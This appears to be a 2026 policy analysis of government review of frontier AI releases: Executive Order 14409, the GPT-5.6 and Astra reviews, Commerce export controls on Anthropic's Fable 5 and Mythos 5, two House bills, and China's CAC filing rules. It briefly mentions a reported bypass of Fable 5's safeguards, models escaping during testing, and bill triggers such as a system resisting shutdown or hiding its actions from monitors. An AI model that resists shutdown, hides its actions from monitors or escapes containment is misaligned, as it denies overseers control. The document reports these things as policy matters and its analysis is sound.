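- **A classified benchmark.** Officials must develop a secret process for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes this determination after consulting other officials. The wording could mean only the threshold, but Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reads it as giving the director the decision on individual models too.
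- **A voluntary framework.** Developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered. They can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners.
- **A disclaimer.** Nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

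The review concerns hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon unless the model was also good at attacking computers. The 30 days are a maximum, with no minimum, and they end when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. Section 3 does not specify what should happen if the testers find something alarming.

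The disclaimer also protects developers less than it seems to, because it limits only what officials may do under section 3. A later section preserves every power that agencies already have by law, and ten days after the signing the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against Anthropic. Another clause bars anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court, so a developer that felt officials had in effect imposed a licence could not sue on the basis of the disclaimer.

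Breaking Defense (2026) noted that developers cannot refuse to have a model benchmarked if the NSA can obtain it, and that the agency may or may not tell them what it concluded. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that the agency uses a test "you can't see or contest" and that only giving it access is voluntary. The label has no legal consequences under the order, so how much his objection matters depends on what officials later do with the label.

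### A framework that outsiders cannot read

On Monday, August 3, a White House official said the voluntary framework was "complete by the deadline" of August 1. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The official would not disclose the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Trump's order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Asked about this, the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, officials told a handful of companies that they would not publish the framework but would hold a public event to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

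Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that show state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined those terms. Officials want to review models that are as close to launch-ready as possible. The review is run by officials from several agencies rather than a single regulator.

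Developers must reportedly keep a submitted model in a high-security environment, log access in detail and limit their own employees' use of it. If so, the framework restricts internal use during the review, which few release rules do. A developer can still avoid the restriction by not taking part.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This is an odd gap for safety, because nobody can recall published weights, so a check before release matters most for these models. The exclusion may help smaller companies that are trying to catch up, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved.

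Keeping the framework secret may also discourage companies from volunteering for it, as people in the industry complained to Semafor. The Congressional Research Service had warned in July that a voluntary scheme could miss risks if major developers stayed away, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. Outsiders cannot tell whether the framework deals with the last two problems without seeing its text.

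By late August it was still unclear whether the programme was fully running. Defense One reported that Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference "We want access to all the models". He would not identify the companies involved or confirm that any had handed over an unreleased system. On September 9 a coalition from the left and the right called for the White House to publish the framework (Stan 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The White House had not done so by October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House does not appear to have published it since.

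### GPT-5.6, from the request to the public launch

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the launch, and Altman discussed it at the White House in early June. The framework did not exist yet, so the two sides improvised.

On Wednesday, June 24, Altman spoke with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Axios, Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

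By June 25, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability, a reference to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Altman wrote to employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" and that wider release might follow a couple of weeks later.

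On Friday, June 26, OpenAI opened a limited preview to about 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), named after the strongest of the three versions, described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) went further, reporting that the government had approved them. According to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), OpenAI said that it shared names and the government gave feedback. The company had foreseen that it might need to stagger the release, but not that officials would go through the customers one by one.

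OpenAI's own rules had not required such a tight limit. It judged that Sol fell short of its Critical level for cybersecurity because, in tests on Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had been planning an open launch for that day. But some of the caution was OpenAI's own, since it gave as one reason for a phased release that tests cannot capture every way people might use a model.

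Over the next eleven days CAISI tested the model further. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions.

On Tuesday, July 7, a person familiar with the talks told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and late that night the company announced a public launch. A White House official disputed this description in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" and that all testing and meetings were voluntary.

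OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on Thursday, July 9. Altman told CNBC that the company had made "many changes" during talks with officials including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but he did not describe the changes (Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*).

The White House was right about the law, since neither the order nor any federal statute made OpenAI wait. But its claim that the scope of the release rested entirely with the company is hard to accept. White House offices asked for the limit, officials went through the customer list, and OpenAI lifted the limit only after more government testing. OpenAI had publicly called the arrangement a bad long-term default and said it went along because this was "the strongest path to broader availability". That explanation suggests OpenAI did not believe it could simply launch.

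The thirteen days did OpenAI little harm and may have made the model safer. Outsiders cannot judge whether it became safer, because neither side has explained what CAISI found or what OpenAI changed.

### GPT-6 Astra and a quieter review

The government's part in the Astra release was much less visible. OpenAI had placed Astra at its Critical level and already delayed its release to strengthen the model's protections. On September 2, the day before the launch, Altman appeared with Lutnick at a meeting of G20 technology ministers in North Carolina and confirmed in an interview that the administration had reviewed the model. He called the review a "productive process" and said it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*).

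OpenAI's account of Astra's safety, published the next day, covers the company's own tests, safeguards and monitoring but does not mention the government review. Astra's staged launch began with organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme and looks like a faster version of the GPT-5.6 rollout. However, OpenAI attributed the earlier slowdown to its own safety work, and Altman did not mention any government request to limit the launch.

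The difference may be because the review had become routine; Altman had predicted in July that it would be "much smoother" the next time. Or OpenAI may have anticipated what officials would ask for and done it first, in which case the government had as much influence as before but no longer needed to use it openly. The public record doesn't settle which explanation is right, but it does show that a more capable model, which OpenAI itself rated as more dangerous, reached the public with less open government involvement than its predecessor. Astra also appears to be the latest model whose developer has publicly confirmed a review, and two releases by the same company are too few to show that the practice has settled.

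### The dispute over "de facto licensing"

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case that the review is a licensing system. Adam Conner, who also wrote the October article on the unpublished framework, argues that officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. He thinks that no single step amounts to licensing but that the steps together do. The export controls on Anthropic turned a request into an implicit threat, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks later.

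Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects that officials can exercise this power in secret and for bad reasons. They could, for example, count one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, or hold back one company's model while letting through a model from a rival in which the president's family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, but without published criteria an outsider would struggle to detect real ones. Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to compulsory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

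Critics with very different politics use similar language. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the limited preview, called the order a de facto involuntary licensing regime. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants stronger federal rules, but its *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* also calls the practice a de facto licensing scheme.

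The administration replies that its order forbids mandatory licensing and that companies take part by choice. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI was already working with officials on GPT-5.6 before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of the same treatment cannot fully explain its cooperation. OpenAI also had its own reasons to cooperate, because a serious attack using its model would have been disastrous for the company. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on August 4 to complain of "unpredictable oversight" and opaque standards (Senator Warner's office (2026)), a criticism that holds whether or not the system is a licence.

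The government's response to a company that released a covered model without review would settle whether the review is voluntary, but no company has publicly tried this. Given what happened to Anthropic, the lack of refusals is weak evidence that companies feel free to refuse. It is also weak evidence of a threat, since companies that expect to pass a review have little reason to decline it. "De facto approval" seems a fair description of the GPT-5.6 review. The evidence is thinner for Astra, although Altman's "of course" suggests that he did not regard refusal as a serious option.

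Mingyan (Iris) Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) accepts the voluntary scheme but questions whether its judgments can be trusted. The NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. There are also no published criteria for a "trusted partner". Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, and that NIST publish criteria for partners. Federal agencies would keep the final decision. The extra step would take time, but the centres already hold defence contracts, have secure facilities, and do not depend on money from AI developers.

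This criticism would also apply to a formal licence. A secret benchmark with the wrong threshold would let a dangerous model through with official approval, which could be worse than no review if customers and other governments relied on that approval. Some secrecy is justified because a published hacking benchmark could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. But this is a reason to hide the test questions, not the procedure or the criteria for partners.

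### The four tests

Measured against the four tests for a binding gate, the written order falls well short, and GPT-5.6 came closer in practice than on paper.

| Test | Order 14409 as written | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law forbids release by default | No | No, but OpenAI held back the public launch at the government's request | No |
| Someone other than the developer decides | Only on whether a model is covered | Officials vetted the first customers and reportedly cleared the public launch; the White House denies giving clearance | OpenAI, as far as the public record shows |
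| Decision comes before release | The review does, if the developer opts in | Yes, for the public launch | The review came first |
| Law punishes release anyway | No | No, though officials had other powers they could use | No |

Suppose again that a developer's outside testers get past its safeguards on Monday, December 7, 2026, and that it wants to release the model on Thursday. The order does not require it to wait. It could decline the review, or offer the government three days of access, which is within the limit of "up to 30 days". Its main concern would be whether someone at the White House or the Commerce Department would ask it to hold the model back, and what would happen if it refused.

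If officials wanted the model out quickly because a foreign rival had just released a stronger one, they could finish the review early or never ask for one, without a waiver, an emergency declaration or a notice in the Federal Register. The company would release its model on Thursday, and the public might never learn that officials had considered asking it to wait. The NSA, which has the largest role in the review and judges how dangerous the models are, also has a reason to hurry because it wants to use them. A presidential memorandum of June 5 directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

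## The June 2026 export-control order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released them three days earlier. It could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until July 1.

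The order was legally binding, unlike the voluntary review. But Commerce issued it to one company, only after the release, and had published no standard that a developer could have checked beforehand. Two House bills from July would give officials clearer powers to stop a model, but neither would require developers to get approval before each release.

### From release to shutdown in three days

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 with its strongest safeguards yet. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing received it, for defensive security work.

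According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several outside groups spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break those safeguards. The US government still issued its order three days after the launch.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" the company needed a licence to send or transfer the models to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*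 (2026).

The order did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut out all users that evening.

### What officials were worried about

According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against helping with hacking, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. The fear was that attackers could reach abilities Anthropic had meant to keep from the public.

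Anthropic considered the finding minor. In its own tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, and that if the government held everyone to this standard, new releases would essentially stop. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) adds that at least one security researcher who had seen Amazon's work called it ordinary defensive research.

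Officials may also have worried about who had access to Mythos. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported US concern that Anthropic had given the model to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, and notes that Anthropic says officials never raised this.

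A ban based on nationality is a poor remedy for a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, which is dangerous whether the user is American or foreign. The ban makes much more sense if officials' real worry was that a Chinese agency or company would get hold of the model.

### How Commerce lifted the order

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, and the two sides talked daily after that. A June 18 letter to Lutnick from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called the order "a significant new application" of export controls that raised important questions for the whole industry.

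On June 26, Lutnick wrote again, lifting the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions listed in an annex because he had decided that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners. The exemption covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that the model would end up with the wrong people.

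The June 26 letter did not mention Fable 5, the version Anthropic had built for ordinary users, so that model remained unavailable. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, became available again first, for organisations the government had approved.

On June 30, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained available only to the approved US organisations, although it no longer required a licence. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to restore access for its other partners, including foreign ones, an arrangement that looks like de facto government approval.

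### The conditions Anthropic accepted

Lutnick's June 30 letter, which Reuters saw, gave three conditions. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists them:

- Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them before others found them.
- It would work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
- It would report malicious activity to the government.

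Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments. When a model materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards so they can test both before a broad release. It will quickly tell them about serious ways around its safeguards and share the fixes for testing. It will also set aside staff and computing power for joint research and help write a voluntary industry standard.

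Anthropic also trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the department's own specialists thought well of the original safeguards, which the rest of the department had treated as a reason for a worldwide ban. CAISI's findings are not public, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account.

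The review under Executive Order 14409 remained voluntary, but Anthropic had a new reason to take part because Commerce had shown it could switch off the company's best product within hours. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

### How an is-informed letter works

Companies can export most American goods and software without a licence. The Export Administration Regulations, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), set out which items, destinations and customers require one. BIS can also add a requirement for a single company by sending it an *is-informed letter*, which privately tells the company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export.

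BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letters often come before a public rule. The June letter was far broader, covering every foreigner in the world instead of a few named buyers.

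Lutnick cited two legal authorities, both described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

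The second provision fits a fear of Chinese espionage, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give that fear a factual basis. But the provision is tied to particular countries, while the letter restricted Canadians and Norwegians as well as Russians. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

The order relied on the concept of a *deemed export* to cover foreigners inside the United States. The law treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, a chip company that shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer in its Texas office is treated as exporting them to India.

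### Whether answering a prompt is an export

A Fable 5 user types a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The weights stay on the provider's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore considers it "a considerable stretch" to call the exchange a release of the technology. BIS itself explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology does not count as a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

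Earlier BIS advisory opinions support the same conclusion. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS took the view that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress is also considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. The bill suggests this but doesn't prove it, since lawmakers sometimes write a bill just to settle a doubt.

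Anthropic could also have argued that the regulations exempt software that is already widely available. Fable 5 had been on public sale for three days.

The government's best reply is based on *distillation*, which means sending a model an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of what a model does, then answering questions gradually transfers the technology, and it matters less that the weights stay with the developer.

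*Harvard Law Review* answers by comparing a chatbot's output to object code, the form of software that computers run. A skilled engineer can laboriously work backwards from object code to something like the source code, which people can read, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the chance that someone might distil a model should not turn a chatbot's answers into a release of its technology.

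Law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another theory, that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop an item already under export control, such as a weapon component. Release would not be in dispute, because the user receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter controlled the models as a whole and did not identify any such item.

The distillation argument explains why a government would want this power, but it is weaker as evidence that Congress granted it. The order seems sounder as applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because anyone who has the weights and the design has the complete model.

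The Commerce Department once had a more natural tool in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to extend export controls to model weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it stifled innovation, and chose not to enforce it. A year later, with no published control on models in use, the department stretched a provision meant for other cases.

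### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic did not take the June order to court. It had confidentially filed for a stock offering a few weeks earlier, which gave it a reason to settle quickly. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued over the order on June 23 in the federal court in Washington, DC, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion makes technology for litigation and has employees in Canada.

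Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was "integral to building and operating its platform". It argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026)), and that a law protecting the free flow of "informational materials" covered the model. Legion asked the judge to vacate the order, and The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion would also seek an injunction.

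Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and no ruling appears to have become public by early December 2026. Courts usually decline to decide disputes that have ended, but Legion could argue that this one continues because Commerce reserved the right to bring the controls back. Unless a judge accepts that argument, the legality of the order will stay unsettled. The next company to receive such a letter will then have only hours to decide whether to obey an order that may be unlawful, and it will almost certainly obey because refusing could bring criminal penalties.

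### How close the order came to a binding gate

From the evening of June 12, US law by default barred Anthropic from supplying the models to foreigners. An official outside the company decided whether to lift the ban, and violations could bring criminal penalties. The order therefore met three of the four tests for a binding gate, at least for foreign users. It failed the fourth because the decision came after the release. The order acted first as a recall and then, for eighteen days, as a gate, because Anthropic could not offer Fable 5 abroad again without Lutnick's consent.

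The order also applied to only one developer. A competitor with an equally capable model needed no licence, although OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request on the day of the partial exemption. Just Security notes that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, which led some observers to suspect the government was singling the company out. Commerce could have addressed that suspicion by publishing the danger it saw and the steps that would remove it.

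Unlike most release rules, the order also restricted internal use by the company's foreign staff. It did not restrict American staff or customers, so it would have offered little protection against a model that was dangerous in anyone's hands.

In June, officials under pressure pulled a model back, using a law designed for other technologies, whereas in accounts of a suspended release check they let a dangerous model out. But one private letter was enough to impose the restriction and another was enough to remove it, and much of what the public knows about the letters comes from journalists who obtained copies. If a war or a rival's release had made officials want Fable 5 back sooner, Lutnick could have written the second letter sooner.

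### The missing standard

Hoefer identifies the policy choice that Commerce made without announcing it. A government can restrict only models that add to what an adversary could already do, or it can restrict any model with a sensitive ability, whatever else is available. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5, that weaker models could do the same things, is strong under the first approach but irrelevant under the second.

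The first approach spares companies from pointless restrictions, but it requires officials to know in detail what every other model in the world can do. The second is easier to run and safer against surprises, since nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. It could also cover nearly every frontier model. Hoefer points out that CAISI already tests models, but no published standard links test results to specific restrictions.

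Two proposals would narrow the gap. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of safeguard failures with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a failure lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. Mayer Brown suggests that once Commerce has identified the technical features that concern it, BIS could publish them in a temporary category of the export-control list, so that every developer could see which features are controlled.

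Anthropic does not object to a government veto in principle. On the night of the shutdown, it wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order did not meet that description. When access returned, it asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Amodei repeated the request in November, when no order was in force, by proposing a legal power to block releases. This suggests the request was more than a reaction to the arbitrary process the company suffered in June.

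### What the two House bills would allow

Two bipartisan bills appeared in the House in late July. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would also override parts of the state laws. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
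|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Trigger | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or a preliminary one for a provisional order | A finding that a listed incident has already happened |
| What the official can stop | Development, release or internal use of a model, in whole or part | Access to a model, or its operation altogether |
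| Time limit | 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days at a time | None stated |
| Court review | Federal district court in Washington, after a final order | Federal appeals court in Washington, on a petition within 60 days |
| Penalty for disobeying | Up to $10 million a day; prison for wilful violations | Up to $20 million a day |
| Status in early December 2026 | Not enacted | Not enacted |

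### How a FRONTIER Act order would work

Suppose the FRONTIER Act were already law. The developer from the earlier example, whose testers get past its safeguards on Monday, December 7, 2026, wants to release on Thursday. The Commerce Secretary hears of it and, on Wednesday, December 9, serves a provisional order that takes effect at once.

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must normally warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too close and the Secretary explains why in writing. The provisional order can last until January 23, 2027. If the developer asks for a hearing on the day the order is issued, the Secretary must hold it and decide by January 8. The provisional order lapses a week later unless the Secretary issues a final order with written findings. A final order issued on January 8 would last until April 8, and the Secretary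 could renew it any number of times, with new findings each time.

Courts could not review the provisional order until a final one was issued, except on constitutional claims. The developer would therefore lose about a month before a judge looked at the evidence. That is a serious loss in a close race, but a judge who suspended the order on its first day could allow the release of a model that nobody can recall.

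The bill would also fix much of what went wrong in June. The Secretary would have to tell Congress about every order within three days and publish final orders, renewals and written decisions to lift them, with redactions for security. An official who wanted to lift an order early during a race with a rival would have to explain the decision in writing. The official could avoid that by letting the order expire, though the bill would still require a notice to Congress explaining the outcome.

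Another clause would make this procedure the only way for the federal government, including the president, to limit a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any other attempt. But the clause might not have stopped the June order, because Lutnick cited a different risk, that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. A later Secretary could cite the same ground and avoid the FRONTIER Act's deadlines and hearings.

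The bill would also have given Anthropic's defence mixed support. Its definition of catastrophic risk from weapons covers only help that is "not publicly available", which favours a company whose rivals offer the same help. But its exclusion for information available elsewhere does not count information from other AI models.

The emergency power could stop a release in advance, but it is not a binding gate, because models could go out by default and the Secretary would have to notice a danger and act before the launch. The bill's other provisions make it somewhat more likely that the Secretary would act in time. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside verifier. The verifier could not stop a release itself, but it would report at least every six months and refer an imminent catastrophic risk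 to the Secretary within 72 hours.

### Why the AI Kill Switch Act would act later

The AI Kill Switch Act would make large developers keep the technical ability to cut off users, slow a system or shut it down. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents this as a way to stop systems that can cause catastrophic harm. Officials could order a shutdown only after a system resists a lawful shutdown, hides its abilities or actions from monitors, pursues goals its developer did not intend, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended conduct.

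The list does not include flaws that researchers report to officials, so the bill would not have authorised the June order. It also would not let officials hold back a model merely because tests showed it to be dangerous.

Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted that the bill came days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. It is doubtful that the bill would have covered even that case, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI's models were under test when they escaped. A regulator could argue that the exclusion ended when the models left the controlled environment, but a similar exclusion in California's law has already proved troublesome.

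A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order if it did so within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The bill sets no end date for a shutdown order, so a developer would depend on the Secretary or the court to lift it. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year in revenue from the technology and offer it through a hosted or similar service. A shutdown order could not reach copies of published weights.

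### Where the bills stand

No committee vote or other later action on either bill appears to have become public by early December 2026. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce both in the new House.

Earlier federal proposals also relied on review or disclosure. In the previous Congress, senators proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department (U.S. Senate's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*), but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. A bipartisan House proposal from 2026 would have required safety reports before a new model's release and outside audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Industry groups objected to the audits as too aggressive.

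## China's security assessment and filing for public AI services

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China generally has to satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, before launch. This rule applies to every company and does not depend on an emergency or a special order. No American or European rule on frontier models comes as close to a standing approval requirement. But the CAC mainly checks whether a model will produce content that the state prohibits. A developer can use a model internally or sell it abroad without filing, and can probably publish its weights without filing too.

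### Which services have to file

The CAC and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, and the rules took effect that August. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

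The Measures do not define that phrase. In practice it covers all public-facing AI services, including chatbots, image generators and APIs open to users, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026). There is no threshold for computing power or revenue, so a start-up's chatbot needs a filing just as a frontier model does. An application that only calls a model someone else has already filed needs only a lighter registration with a local CAC office.

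### How a filing became an approval

The written rule is weaker than the practice. The Library of Congress (2023) notes that a draft from April 2023 required providers to apply to the CAC for an assessment before serving the public. The final Article 17 does not say that the assessment must come before launch. It refers to the filing procedure in the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which gave companies until ten working days after launch to file.

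The CAC nonetheless built a second, tougher procedure for generative AI. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous account by Bit Wise that draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024, describes it best. The company submits its self-assessment, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions, and gives the provincial office accounts for trying the unreleased model. Officials, or outside agencies working for them, then test it. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test again until the CAC is satisfied.

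Scholars have disagreed about whether the filing process is closer to registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' observation that many firms only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan thought the process was closer to licensing, because regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied. The interviews support Sheehan. Pi and colleagues also classify the system as pre-market approval, though they note that the rounds of testing have no explicit legal basis.

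By the four tests, this is a binding gate in practice, since an outside official decides before release and a provider that launches anyway risks a forced takedown, fines and, in extreme cases, prosecution. It may not meet the test that the law itself forbids release by default, because the ban on launching early comes more from how the regulator applies the rules than from Article 17. Still, providers have a written duty to file, backed by penalties, and OpenAI faced neither when it held back GPT-5.6 at the White House's request.

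### The numbers a model has to reach

A national standard, in force since November 1, 2025, sets out the assessment. It is formally only a recommendation, but regulators use it as the benchmark for filing. The English translation, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists 31 risks:

- eight violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, harming the national image or spreading pornography
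- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as their privacy
- two kinds of inaccurate or useless answer, for sensitive services such as medical information

The provider writes its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it every month. The bank must include at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. The provider also needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and another of at least 500 that it must not refuse.

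| What the assessment checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Generated answers | 1,000 questions checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks, on each check |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 | No more than 5% refused |
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample | Source rejected if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy" |
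| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The questions that a model must not refuse cover subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. A model fails if it declines more than 15 of 300 such questions, so a company cannot pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

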